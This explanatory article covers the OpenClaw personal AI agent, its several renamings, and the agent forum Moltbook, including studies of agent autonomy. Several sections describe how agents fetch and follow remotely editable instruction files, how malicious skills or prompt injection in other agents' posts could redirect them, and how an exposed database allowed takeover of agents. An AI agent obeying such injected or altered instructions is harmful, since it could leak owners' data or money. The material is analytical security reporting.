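# Moltbook and OpenClaw, the personal AI agent formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot

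## What are OpenClaw and Moltbook, and why did the agent change its name?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on January 28, 2026. Most of the forum's members run on OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) described OpenClaw as a tool that Steinberger built to manage his own digital life, and Moltbook as a place where such agents "compare notes".

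An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act as well as write. The program gives the model a request and a set of tools, such as running a command or sending a message. The model chooses a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done. Steinberger gives an example in *Transcript for OpenClaw*, from an early 2026 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. On a trip to Marrakesh, he absent-mindedly sent a voice message to an early version of his agent, which he had built to handle only text and images. The agent identified the file's audio format, converted it, found a key for OpenAI's services on his computer, sent the recording off for transcription and answered his question.

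OpenClaw runs on a machine its owner controls, such as a laptop, a home server or a rented server. The owner talks to it through an ordinary chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The language model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and The Information noted that owners can choose which model to use. People use OpenClaw to send email, summarise their inboxes, keep their calendars and check in for flights, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Written instructions called skills tell it how to do new tasks, and a timer can trigger it without a message from its owner.

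Moltbook looks much like Reddit, with threads sorted into topic groups. Schlicht intended only agents to post, comment and vote, while people read. An owner vouches for an agent by posting on X, but at first the site had no way to check whether a member was really a program.

### Five names in under ten weeks

Steinberger calls OpenClaw "name number five" for his project. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) checked the count by running a script over the history of the project's README, its introductory file on the code-hosting site GitHub. He also found five names, not counting a change in capitalization.

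| Date in the README | Name | Description beside it |
|---|---|---|
| November 24, 2025 | Warelay | WhatsApp Relay CLI |
| December 3, 2025 | Clawdis | WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents; from December 19, Personal AI Assistant |
| January 4, 2026 | Clawdbot | Personal AI Assistant |
| January 27, 2026 | Moltbot | Personal AI Assistant |
| January 30, 2026 | OpenClaw | Personal AI Assistant |

Some chronologies date the name Clawdbot from January 2. The README changed on January 4, and OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) lists "rename completion" in that day's release, so the switch may well have begun a little earlier.

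Steinberger wrote the first version of Warelay, short for WhatsApp relay, in about an hour. It passed WhatsApp messages to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and sent back the answers. He found Claude Code's tone sycophantic and nothing like a friend's on WhatsApp, so he told the agent how he wanted it to behave and had it write its own instructions and give itself a name. He does not quite say that the agent chose "Clawd" itself, but the character dates from this point.

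Clawd was the lobster persona of Steinberger's own assistant, while Clawdbot was software that anyone could download and give a different character. OpenClaw's lore page, a half-joking history in the project's documentation, describes Clawd as "living in a Clawdbot" and dates the character from November 25, 2025 to January 27, 2026, when it became Molty. Steinberger's post announcing the final name on OpenClaw's blog uses the character's name for the software in its subtitle, "The journey from Clawd to Moltbot to OpenClaw", although the software was still called Warelay in November.

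The lobster began as a pun, since "Clawd" sounds like Claude and contains the word "claw". Steinberger, a fan of the British television series *Doctor Who*, pictured his lobster inside a TARDIS, the time machine the show's hero travels in. The lobster was the assistant, and the TARDIS was the harness, the program around the language model. He could not call the software TARDIS, so it became Clawdis. OpenClaw Lab's *The Lore of Moltbot* preserves an older version of the lore, which turns the same idea into a story about a "Space Lobster" in need of a home. Steinberger told Fridman that he had no grand plan behind the space lobster and just wanted to make it weird.

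He says Clawdis "never really rolled off the tongue" either, and that he liked the Clawdbot domain he got because it was short and catchy. He did not expect the project to become big enough for anyone to mind.

(The interview transcript needs some care on all this, because it misspells most of the names. Clawdis appears as "Claude's", Moltbot as "Mod Bot" and Anthropic, once, as "Entropik". In several places "Claude" stands where Steinberger must mean Clawd.)

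### What Anthropic asked for

Clawdbot spread quickly in January 2026, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked Steinberger to rename it. His several accounts of the request vary a good deal in tone.

On the day he announced OpenClaw, he wrote on his blog that Anthropic's legal team had "politely asked us to reconsider", and added "Fair enough." But a few days earlier he had said on X that the change was not his decision, according to Business Insider's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic 'forced' him to rename the viral AI agent*. He was not allowed to drop the "d" and use "Clawbot" either. Business Insider's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic was 'really nice' in renaming email* reported that he also praised the company for sending someone internal instead of lawyers.

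According to the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, which has the most detail, an Anthropic employee first contacted Steinberger in a "very friendly email" that nonetheless said he had to change the name quickly. Steinberger asked for two days. He needed a name with matching web domains, an X handle, a GitHub name and package names, and could not find one he liked. He did not sleep for two nights. He then learned from a second friendly email that the lawyers were getting uneasy.

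These accounts are compatible. The request was courteous but left Steinberger no real choice, which is enough to explain both "politely" and "forced". The interview and the second Business Insider report both say that an employee outside the legal team wrote to him, and the blog's "legal team" seems to be shorthand. The Information wrote of "legal threats", which is stronger than anything in Steinberger's own accounts, though an email about uneasy lawyers comes close to a legal threat. Anthropic does not seem to have published its side, so nearly everything known about the exchange comes from Steinberger.

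Anthropic may have had a case against the name Clawdbot. Steinberger said that he had looked the name up and found no trademark, while Business Insider's second report says Anthropic owns the Clawd trademark as well as the name Claude. They could both be right, because in the United States a company can gain rights in a name by using it in trade, without registering it, and Anthropic was using Clawd as the name of Claude Code's mascot. Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot* says that Clawdbot resembled Claude Code in many ways. Customers could confuse two similar tools when one is called Clawdbot and the other has a mascot called Clawd, and Scientific American reports that Anthropic wanted to avoid confusion.

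According to the lore page, the whole name change happened in one morning. Anthropic's email arrived at 5am on January 27, the community proposed hundreds of names on the chat service Discord (including Shelldon, Pinchy and Thermidor), and Steinberger had decided by 6:14am. This is hard to reconcile with two days' grace and two sleepless nights, unless the 5am email was the second one. Steinberger settles the matter with the same oath in both the lore page and the interview, and in the interview he says it just after the email about the lawyers, which slightly supports this explanation.

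The page's wording is unreliable, however. In the current version, Steinberger chooses "openclaw" at 6:14am and "OpenClaw won" that morning's vote, although nobody had proposed that name yet. The January 27 version, on Moltbot's documentation site, reads "Moltbot won". Someone evidently replaced the old name with the new one throughout, probably by script, since another stored copy of OpenClaw's lore has Molty "living in a OpenClaw", where "a" still fits the word that was replaced. In the current version, Steinberger also addresses his assistant as "openclaw" in a group chat on December 3, 2025, when the character was still called Clawd.

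### The stolen accounts

By then, cryptocurrency speculators had created tokens in the project's name, and they pestered Steinberger to endorse the tokens and claim a share of the fees. He says that someone came into the project's Discord server to advertise them about every half hour, and that his notifications on X became unusable. An official account would have been very valuable to the speculators, because a token looks genuine when the project seems to promote it.

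The renaming gave them their opening. When a user of X or GitHub changes an account's name, the old name becomes free, and neither service held it back for the previous user. Steinberger knew this and had a plan for X. He opened two browser windows, one with the project's account, which he would rename to Moltbot, and one with an empty account, which would take over the name Clawdbot. He pressed the button in the first window and moved the mouse to the second. In those five seconds, by his estimate, somebody's script took the old name. The account was soon promoting tokens and serving malware. (Business Insider's summary has the Moltbot handle as the stolen one, but the step-by-step account in the interview points to the old name.)

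He then went to GitHub and, confused by its menus, renamed his personal account instead of the project's. He noticed about 30 seconds later, but by then somebody had claimed his old username and was serving malware from it. On npm, where programmers download JavaScript packages, he had reserved an account but not the main package name. He lost that name too, during the minute or so it took to upload the package.

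Friends at X and GitHub helped him undo the damage. GitHub took a few hours, partly because the repair ran into bugs in its platform, and X took about a day to restore the redirect. Meanwhile a fake coin, $CLAWD, reached a market value of US$16 million, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. Steinberger announced that it was a scam and that he would "never do a coin". He told Fridman that he was close to tears and to deleting the project, but kept it because other people had put time into it and had plans for it.

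### From Moltbot to OpenClaw

The name Moltbot lasted less than three days. It had a decent meaning, since lobsters molt in order to grow and the project was growing fast. In the blog post, Steinberger says the name came from a "chaotic 5am Discord brainstorm", while in the interview he says he took it because he had a set of domains for it. Both may be true if the Discord group suggested the name and the domains settled his choice. But he had doubts from the start. He wrote on the blog that the name "never quite rolled off the tongue", and he told Fridman that after all the drama he could not live with it. Nothing in his accounts suggests that Anthropic was involved in this second change.

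He slept on the question once more and came up with OpenClaw, with "open" for open source and "claw" for the lobster. This time he prepared by buying the domains and having trademark searches done, which came back clear. He also called "Sam", evidently Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to ask whether a name beginning with "Open" would be a problem. Steinberger did not think OpenAI could claim the word, but after the previous week he wanted confirmation.

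He compares the rest to a war game. A few contributors helped him list every account name they would need to occupy. He watched X for any mention of "OpenClaw", in case the name had leaked, and created decoy names to mislead anyone watching him. He paid $10,000 for a business account on X to claim a handle that had been unused since 2016. Changing the name inside the software required more than a search-and-replace, and it took Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, about ten hours.

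Nearly all of this worked. According to the lore page, the January 30 migration of GitHub, X, npm and the documentation took three hours. Speculators still launched an $OPENCLAW token within minutes, but they did not get the accounts. The one failure was with the old web addresses. Steinberger says he had to hand them over to Anthropic and could not leave redirects, so old links would lead to an error page. Meanwhile, somebody had copied the project's website and was using the copy to spread malware. Steinberger thought trademark practice could handle this more safely, since people who search for the old name may end up on sites he doesn't control.

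### How Moltbook got its name

Schlicht launched his forum, Moltbook, on January 28, while the agent was called Moltbot. The README carried that name for about 56 hours, from the evening of January 27 to the early morning of January 30, Central European Time. Willison, writing just after the second renaming, explained Moltbook as "Facebook for your Molt", where a "Molt" is one of these assistants under its previous name. The forum's installation commands also use the earlier name, putting its files in a folder called ".moltbot" on the owner's machine.

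So the forum kept the root "molt", which the agent dropped two days later. It also adopted the agent's lobster theme. Moltbook's topic groups are called "submolts", modeled on Reddit's subreddits, and one of them is m/lobsterchurch. In their posts, some agents also set up a mock religion, Crustafarianism. Its Church of Molt has a website with five tenets, a Genesis and sixty-four seats for prophets, which agents supposedly filled in less than a day. The church claims they did so of their own accord.

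Moltbook extended the lobster theme to its security in February 2026, when it introduced a test meant to keep out people rather than bots. Anyone submitting a post had a short time to solve a lobster-themed arithmetic problem written in garbled text, which a language model can read much faster than a person can. Critics soon pointed out that a person could use a simple script to pass the puzzle to a language model and post the answer.

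## How does an OpenClaw agent join Moltbook and keep coming back?

An OpenClaw agent joins Moltbook by following a page of instructions. The owner only has to start the process and vouch for the agent at the end. On January 30, 2026, Moltbook's homepage gave owners a one-sentence message to send to their agent, asking it to read a file called skill.md on the site and follow the instructions there (Willison, 2026, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*).

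The file is the core of a skill, and people share thousands of other skills on a site called ClawHub. Some include scripts as well as written instructions. The language model reads the instructions and runs whatever commands they contain, so the owner needs no technical knowledge at this stage. This also lets a malicious skill do anything the agent can do, including, as Willison notes, stealing the owner's cryptocurrency.

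### Joining, step by step

The agent first creates a folder on the owner's machine and saves Moltbook's files in it. On January 30 there were four: the skill file (skill.md), a heartbeat file, a file on private messages and a metadata file. Version 1.7.0 of the skill file lists only three and lets the agent read them on the website instead of saving them.

The agent then registers by sending a name and a short description to Moltbook's API, the interface that lets programs use the site without a browser. It needs no password or existing account. Moltbook sends back an API key, a claim link and a short verification code such as "reef-X4B2". The API key is a secret string that the agent attaches to every later request so that Moltbook can identify the agent.

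Next, the agent passes the claim link to its owner, who posts a verification message on X. This changes the agent's status from pending to claimed. *Form Without Function*, a University of Passau study by Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), also mentions a check by email.

The skill file describes the claim as a safeguard against spam, with a rule of "One bot per X account". But a post on X can't show that a program writes the agent's posts, because a person with the API key can send the same requests. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which uses data up to March 29, found that Moltbook still did not verify that a program was writing the posts, even though it had introduced its lobster puzzles by then.

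The last step in the skill file is for the agent to add Moltbook to its list of regular tasks. Without this step, the agent would return only when its owner asked, because a language model does nothing between requests. The file also includes the encouragement to "Be the friend who shows up." Owners can still ask for a visit at any time, and the file includes suggested requests, such as telling the agent to post about what the two of them did that day.

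### The two timers

OpenClaw's timer, the heartbeat, wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), a documentation page from mid-January, the program then tells the model to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md on the owner's machine and "Follow it strictly." If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code word, which the program discards so that the owner isn't bothered. Every wake-up runs the model, which costs money, but owners can change the interval or switch the heartbeat off.

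This local HEARTBEAT.md is a plain text file meant for a short checklist of tasks, such as checking the inbox. The agent can edit it when its owner asks, and an owner who tells the agent to follow skill.md has in effect asked. In January, the Moltbook entry had the agent check whether at least four hours had passed since its last visit. If so, the agent was to fetch the remote heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server, follow it and record the time. The remote file contained the steps for the visit, such as looking through the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

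Each heartbeat wakes the agent, which then reads the Moltbook entry in its checklist to see whether a visit is due. By default, the agent wakes every half hour, or 48 times a day. With at least four hours between visits, it can go to Moltbook at most 6 times a day. At the other wake-ups, it goes on to the rest of its checklist. After Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes, the agent could visit at every wake-up, up to 48 times a day.

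Both figures are upper limits, and an agent that followed the rule exactly would probably make fewer visits. If it records the time two minutes after waking, only three hours and 58 minutes will have passed eight wake-ups later, so it will wait for the ninth and make about five visits a day. Under the 30-minute rule, the same delay would make it skip every other wake-up, leaving 24 visits a day. In practice, a language model may well visit anyway when it is two minutes early.

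Zerhoudi and colleagues say the interval between checks dropped from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5. But Schlicht told NBC News on January 30 that agents checked Moltbook about every half hour. Willison copied the four-hour instruction from skill.md that same day, so Schlicht was not describing the file's instruction at the time. He may have meant OpenClaw's default timer.

Agents may not all have switched on February 5. Each agent's interval is stored in its local HEARTBEAT.md, so an agent that joined in January would keep the old interval until it rewrote the entry. The interval also differs between copies of the skill on other sites. It is four hours in one copy on ClawHub and 30 minutes in one from Implexa.

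### Instructions on someone else's server

Moltbook's operator can change what thousands of agents do, without touching their owners' machines, by editing the remote heartbeat.md. Each agent will pick up the new version at its next check-in. OpenClaw's standing request has the model follow the local file strictly, and the local file has it follow the remote one. The owner approved this arrangement once, when the agent joined, and doesn't see later versions of the remote file unless he looks for them.

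Within two days of the launch, Willison wrote that, given this mechanism, "we better hope the owner of moltbook.com never rug pulls" or has his site compromised. In cryptocurrency slang, a rug pull is when a project's founders suddenly turn on the people who trusted them. The risk is greater than with an ordinary website because many OpenClaw agents can read their owner's email and run commands on the owner's computer. The model might refuse a plainly harmful instruction, and Willison thought the latest models were better at this, but still very far from guaranteed safe. ClawHub flags its copy of the Moltbook skill for "suspicious patterns".

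There is some evidence of how much the files influence agents in ordinary use. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 41 snapshots of Moltbook's instruction files from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, covering January 30 to March 5. They included 27 snapshots of skill.md, 12 of the remote heartbeat.md and 2 of a later file called rules.md. The researchers found six changes between successive versions and compared forum activity in the seven days before and after each one (four days after for the last change).

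| Date | Change in the instructions | Activity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| February 5 | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds; posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| February 8 | In its first 24 hours, an agent may make 3 posts and 20 comments and join 1 new community | First-day actions per new agent fell 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96; communities per agent fell from 1.42 to 1.04 |
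| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main group, m/general | Daily crypto posts there fell 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 |
| February 25 | Puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following other agents | Daily posts rose 160%, from 12,176 to 31,629; spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% of posts |
| About March 1 | New, shorter heartbeat checklist | Daily posts fell 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616; comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8% |

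Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits and explicit steps in the checklist changed what agents did, while general advice did not. Their best example is voting. The skill file had long included advice to upvote good posts, but the checklist did not include voting until March, and 97.3% of comments over the whole period received no upvotes.

The conclusion is plausible, but the individual results are weaker than the percentages suggest. Moltbook was growing and changing very fast, and the study has no comparison group that kept the old instructions. The shutdown described below also happened in the weeks around the first two changes.

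The 88% fall in new agents' activity makes the limits on them look like the clearest success, but nearly all of the fall was in comments. Posts hardly changed, going from 3.78 to 3.57 per new agent, which is still above the limit of three. If actions are posts plus comments, as elsewhere in the study, new agents went from about 29 comments on their first day to fewer than one, a larger drop than a limit of 20 can explain. Something else must have changed, perhaps the kind of agent that was joining, since the whole forum shifted from commenting to mass posting around February 11.

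The cryptocurrency rule may have had little effect in its first week. Crypto posts in m/general fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that other posts fell by roughly 79%.

The puzzles and the looser rules on following both arrived on February 25, so nobody can separate their effects. The archived file may also have lagged behind the site, because 60.3% of posts in the week before already carried a "verified" label.

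The March rewrite comes closest to a direct test of checklist steps, and its results are mixed. The new checklist made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The new step on upvoting was followed by a rise of 0.4 percentage points. Zerhoudi and colleagues credit the big fall in posting to the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", which was in the checklist but worded much like advice. These results also rest on only four days of data.

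If a "hard limit" means that Moltbook's server refuses a fourth post, it would stop a person's script as well as an agent, so it isn't evidence of whether agents obey written instructions. The operator's power over agents comes from the text they fetch and follow, so the March rewrite is more relevant to that power than any cap.

The files may also have accidentally influenced where agents posted. Every posting example in the 41 snapshots used m/general, and 63.4% of all posts were made there. Zerhoudi and colleagues see a connection, though they also found that about 64% of the posts in m/general were automated attempts to create cryptocurrency tokens.

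### Instructions in other agents' posts

An agent visiting Moltbook reads posts by others as well as text from the site's operator. A language model cannot always distinguish text it should act on from text it should only read. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this weakness.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, tried to measure how often posts contain instructions by searching 39,026 posts from 14,490 agents for words that suggest an action. They found at least one such word in 7,173 posts, or 18.4%. This measure is very loose because a single "use", "run" or "should" was enough. A post saying that agents should be kind to each other would count, and most of the matching posts were probably harmless. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a much narrower count by the Simula Research Laboratory, which identified prompt injection in 2.6% of the content it examined.

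Manik and Wang also sorted 5,712 comments by keyword and found that warnings were more common under posts with action words than under others. They take this as a sign that agents police each other without human oversight. But they assume that agents wrote everything in their data, which Moltbook could not guarantee, and they could not see whether any agent carried out an instruction it had read.

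### The exposed database

The joining process depends on the API key staying secret, but in Moltbook's first days anyone who knew where to look could get the keys and every other secret the process creates. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* first reported this on January 31, after the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found that the site's database lacked a basic access control. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* quotes him as saying that the database exposed each agent's API key, claim token and verification code, along with the link to its owner.

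The security company Wiz found the same fault independently. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported that it exposed about 1.5 million API keys, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys to other companies' services. Outsiders could also edit existing posts, which was arguably worse than the leak because thousands of agents were reading those posts on a schedule. Schlicht had said publicly that he had AI write all of the site's code.

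The database also showed that the claim step had done little to limit registrations. The 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how many agents one person could register, and Wiz concluded that the network was largely "humans operating fleets of bots".

Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found that all but eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents in their data had exactly one agent. The results probably differ because Wiz divided all registrations by the number of owners, and most registered agents never had an owner. If the rule of one agent per X account held, about 17,000 agents had completed the claim and nearly 1.5 million had only registered. Moltbook's June 2026 figures fit this explanation, with about 207,000 human-verified agents among 2.9 million registrations.

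Moltbook may have had bot farms, although Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that it had none. One person can open many X accounts, and 71.1% of the accounts in their data had neither a profile picture nor a bio.

### The shutdown and the new keys

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on January 31, and Moltbook finished the last of several rounds of fixes at 01:00 on February 1. The leaked keys were still unsafe after the database was repaired, so Moltbook also took the site offline and replaced every agent's key.

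The main shutdown most likely lasted from February 1 to February 3, though sources disagree and Li's own dates are inconsistent. He describes a 44-hour shutdown, and his introduction says the site went offline on February 1. But his methods section gives the shutdown as 17:35 UTC on January 31 to 13:25 on February 3, which is almost 68 hours. A start at 17:35 on February 1 gives 43 hours and 50 minutes, so "January 31" is almost certainly a mistake. There may also have been a brief interruption on January 31, when the story broke.

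The blackout was probably partial. Li himself counts 101 comments from four very active accounts on February 2. *MoltNet* (2026) combines ten collections of Moltbook data and lists four of them as including that day. Moltbook does not seem to have published its own dates for the blackout.

When the site came back, the old keys no longer worked, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand because the heartbeat could not do it. Until then, an agent would still wake on time and could fetch the remote heartbeat.md, which requires no key, but it could not post or comment. Li used the order in which agents returned to test whether posting times can reveal human involvement.

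Many agents may never have returned. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the largest group of agents that went inactive last appeared around February 1 and 2. They attribute this to a wave of new agents that didn't last. The new keys are another likely cause, since an agent whose owner had lost interest would have dropped out at that point.

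## Can the regular check-in show which posts the agents made on their own?

The regular check-in can show which posts the agents made on their own only to a limited extent. An agent that posts at very even intervals is probably following a timer, but uneven intervals don't show that a person was behind the posts. In February 2026, Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used timing to argue that people were behind most of the dramatic posts that made Moltbook famous. He may be right about those posts, but his timing evidence is weak.

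His argument starts from the heartbeat, OpenClaw's timer. If the timer sends an agent to Moltbook every four hours, the agent's posts should be about four hours apart. An owner can tell the agent to post at any moment, which breaks this pattern.

### Measuring the rhythm

Li measures regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. If an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, the average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.63 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.16. An agent with gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 12, 0.5 and 7 hours also has an average of 4 hours, but its standard deviation is about 4.76 hours and its coefficient is about 1.19. Posting at completely random times gives a coefficient of around 1 in the long run.

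Li's study classifies an author as autonomous if its coefficient is under 0.5, human-influenced if it is over 1.0, and unclear if it falls in between. He collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 authors over fourteen days, from January 27 to February 10. He left out comments because an agent may reply as soon as another agent mentions it, regardless of its timer. Only 9,838 authors had at least the five posts he required. Of these, he classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

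The paper still contains results from an earlier analysis that required only three posts and put 26.5% of authors in the autonomous group and 36.8% in the human-influenced group. Three posts have only two gaps between them, too few to reveal a rhythm. An author who posts three times at random will score under 0.5 between a third and a half of the time, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. With five posts, the figure is still 13% to 20%, so some of the 15.3% may be in the autonomous group by chance.

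### How a timer can produce uneven gaps

An agent can visit Moltbook without posting. Suppose it wakes exactly on schedule and posts with probability p each time. The number of wake-ups between posts then has an average of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1−p)/p, so the coefficient of variation is √(1−p). (This calculation and the ones below are not in Li's paper.) The agent counts as autonomous only if p is more than 0.75. If it posts on half its visits, its coefficient is about 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group even though nobody has prompted it.

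Choosiness alone can't explain the large human-influenced group, since √(1−p) never exceeds 1, but the 44-hour shutdown in early February could explain part of it. For example, an agent that posts exactly every four hours would have a coefficient of about 1.34 after thirty normal gaps and one of 44 hours, which would make it look human-influenced. It would need 77 normal gaps, or almost 13 days of posting, to get back under 1.0. Together with the shutdown, that is longer than the fourteen-day study.

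Li describes removing only gaps of less than one second. If he left in the gap from the shutdown, every agent that posted strictly every four hours before and after it would count as human-influenced, provided it had the required five posts. This can't have affected every author, because he reports that 37,130 of them first posted after his initial ten-day period, when the site was already back.

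Li assumes the four-hour rule throughout, but Moltbook switched to half-hourly check-ins on February 5, which creates a similar problem. An agent that posted every four hours for two days and then every half hour for five days would score about 1.12, even if it never missed a visit.

Ordinary faults also disturb the timing of check-ins. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes for a week. On a perfect schedule, each agent would have had 504 sessions, but each had about 400. When sessions ran into server or rate limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency.

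The philosopher Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, makes the same objection to Li directly. She agrees that regular timing can prove automation, but says irregular timing is only weak evidence of a person. An agent may wake early because another agent mentions it, retry after an error, or stop because its owner has closed the laptop or run out of credit with the model's provider. Her reply seems to be the only detailed one so far, and nobody appears to have repeated Li's classification with the shutdown gap removed.

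### The shutdown as a test

Li had no list of posts known to have been prompted by people, so he used the shutdown to check his method. Every agent needed a new key afterward, and he expected those under close human control to return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

The 36.9% evidently comes from the earlier three-post analysis. Under the five-post rule, the overall figure is 54.8%, which makes the difference smaller. A more serious problem is that an author who posted both before and soon after the shutdown has a gap of about 44 hours in its record. If that gap stayed in the data, it would make most returning authors look irregular, however their agents worked. The comparison group includes many authors with no such gap, because they joined later or never came back.

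Even a clear result would mostly show which agents had owners who were paying attention. An owner who reconnected his agent within an hour may then have left it to run on its timer for weeks.

The paper also contradicts itself on whether timer-driven agents or people came back first. In another passage, Li calculates the coefficient over three-day windows and finds that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% just after it. He says timer-driven agents resumed before people did because they needed no reconfiguration. This explanation is the opposite of the 87.7% result, and it can't be right if every agent needed a new key.

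His other checks don't help much. He scored posts for signs such as promotion and forced talk about being an AI, and he looked at the X accounts of the agents' owners. In the abstract, he describes these signals as agreeing with the timing, but in the fuller analysis he found almost no association, with a Cramér's V of 0.04 for each on a scale from 0 to 1. Li concludes that the signals measure different things. That is possible, but it leaves the shutdown as his main evidence. He also warns that he worked under extreme time pressure, relied heavily on AI tools and may have left errors in the paper.

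### Bursts too fast for a person

Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same coefficient to 100 agents and drew the opposite conclusion. They chose the most active agents that were still posting near the end of their 40-day study and counted comments as well as posts. With a threshold of 0.7, they classified 99 of the 100 as irregular. They took this as a sign of automation because the typical gaps between actions were far too short for a person. The most active agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

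The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since a timer can produce bursts of activity. An agent that wakes every four hours and does four things a minute apart would have gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 237 minutes, repeated all day, and a coefficient of about 1.70. A high coefficient alone therefore doesn't show whether an owner was prompting the agent on impulse or the program was doing several things each time it woke. Li avoids much of this problem by leaving out comments.

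Zerhoudi and colleagues are surely right that programs sent these messages, but the programs may not have been OpenClaw agents acting on their own judgment. A language model can't read a post and write a fresh reply in 0.012 seconds, so the messages were probably prepared in advance or produced by many requests running at once. The researchers themselves suggest batch-processing bots.

Lewis uses similar bursts to argue that three early agents were not human puppets. One of them, eudaemon_0, made 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of its comments, of 704 and 763 characters, arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart, so nobody typed and sent them by hand. But an owner could produce the same timing by asking for a hundred comments on a chosen subject in a single message. Eudaemon_0 wrote mostly about trust between agents, and its regular job was helping its owner build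 a security tool for agents. It may have picked the subject because of its work, or its owner may have chosen it for publicity.

A post's timing is evidence of what triggered it, but the dispute is mostly about who decided its content. An owner can write a manifesto and have the agent publish it at the next check-in, which makes the post look autonomous. Conversely, an agent called S1nth, which Lewis quotes, wrote that its owner had told it to go and post while he scrolled on his phone. If that is true, the owner triggered the post but the agent chose the words.

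### Daily rhythms and sheer volume

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) instead looked at the time of day and found that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours. Since agents don't sleep, the paper treats this as indirect evidence that people were running most of them interactively. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) repeats this interpretation.

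The daily cycle shows that people affected when agents posted, but not that they prompted individual posts. An agent on a laptop stops when its owner shuts the lid at night. New agents also tend to start when their owners are awake, and they produced a large share of the activity during the launch.

The number of posts suggests that the agents did post on their own. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to October 6. They accept that nobody can fully verify the agents' autonomy, but they find it implausible that people controlled so many individual interactions. This argument is convincing for the forum as a whole, but it has little bearing on a few famous posts, which a handful of people could easily have dictated. Much of the volume was also crude spam. About half of the stored comments were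 under 33,578 posts that bots had flooded.

### Who wrote the viral posts?

Li picked six themes that had attracted wide attention and used keywords to find the first post or comment on each. He then checked the timing of its author's posts and compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | First author's timing | Share before and after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
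| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | Probably started by people |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | Probably started by people |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.48 | Probably started by people |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 0.43% to 0.06% | Probably started by people |
| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts | 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by Moltbook's skill.md |
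| Secret languages | Too few posts | 0.75% to 0.48% | Mixed evidence |

He stresses that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. But he could classify only four of the first authors, and 15.3% of all classified authors were autonomous, so four authors picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Finding three irregular authors among the four is also unsurprising, because more than half of all authors are irregular.

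The falling shares are no better as evidence. Li takes them as a sign that people had to keep these themes going. But talk of "my human" fell almost fourfold, more than talk of consciousness did, even though he attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instructions.

The consciousness case shows how uncertain the method is. Li traces the theme to a January 28 post about error correction, which he considers too sophisticated for an agent to have written without human help. This is a poor argument, because language models write such essays easily. The post appears to be by an agent called Dominus, since Lewis lists a Dominus post with a matching title. She also found that Dominus submitted a 601-character comment that night, 0.43 seconds after its previous one. So a program was sending at least some of the messages from this supposedly human-driven account, though its owner may still have suggested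 the topics.

There is better evidence of human involvement in particular cases, and it doesn't depend on any theory about timers. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

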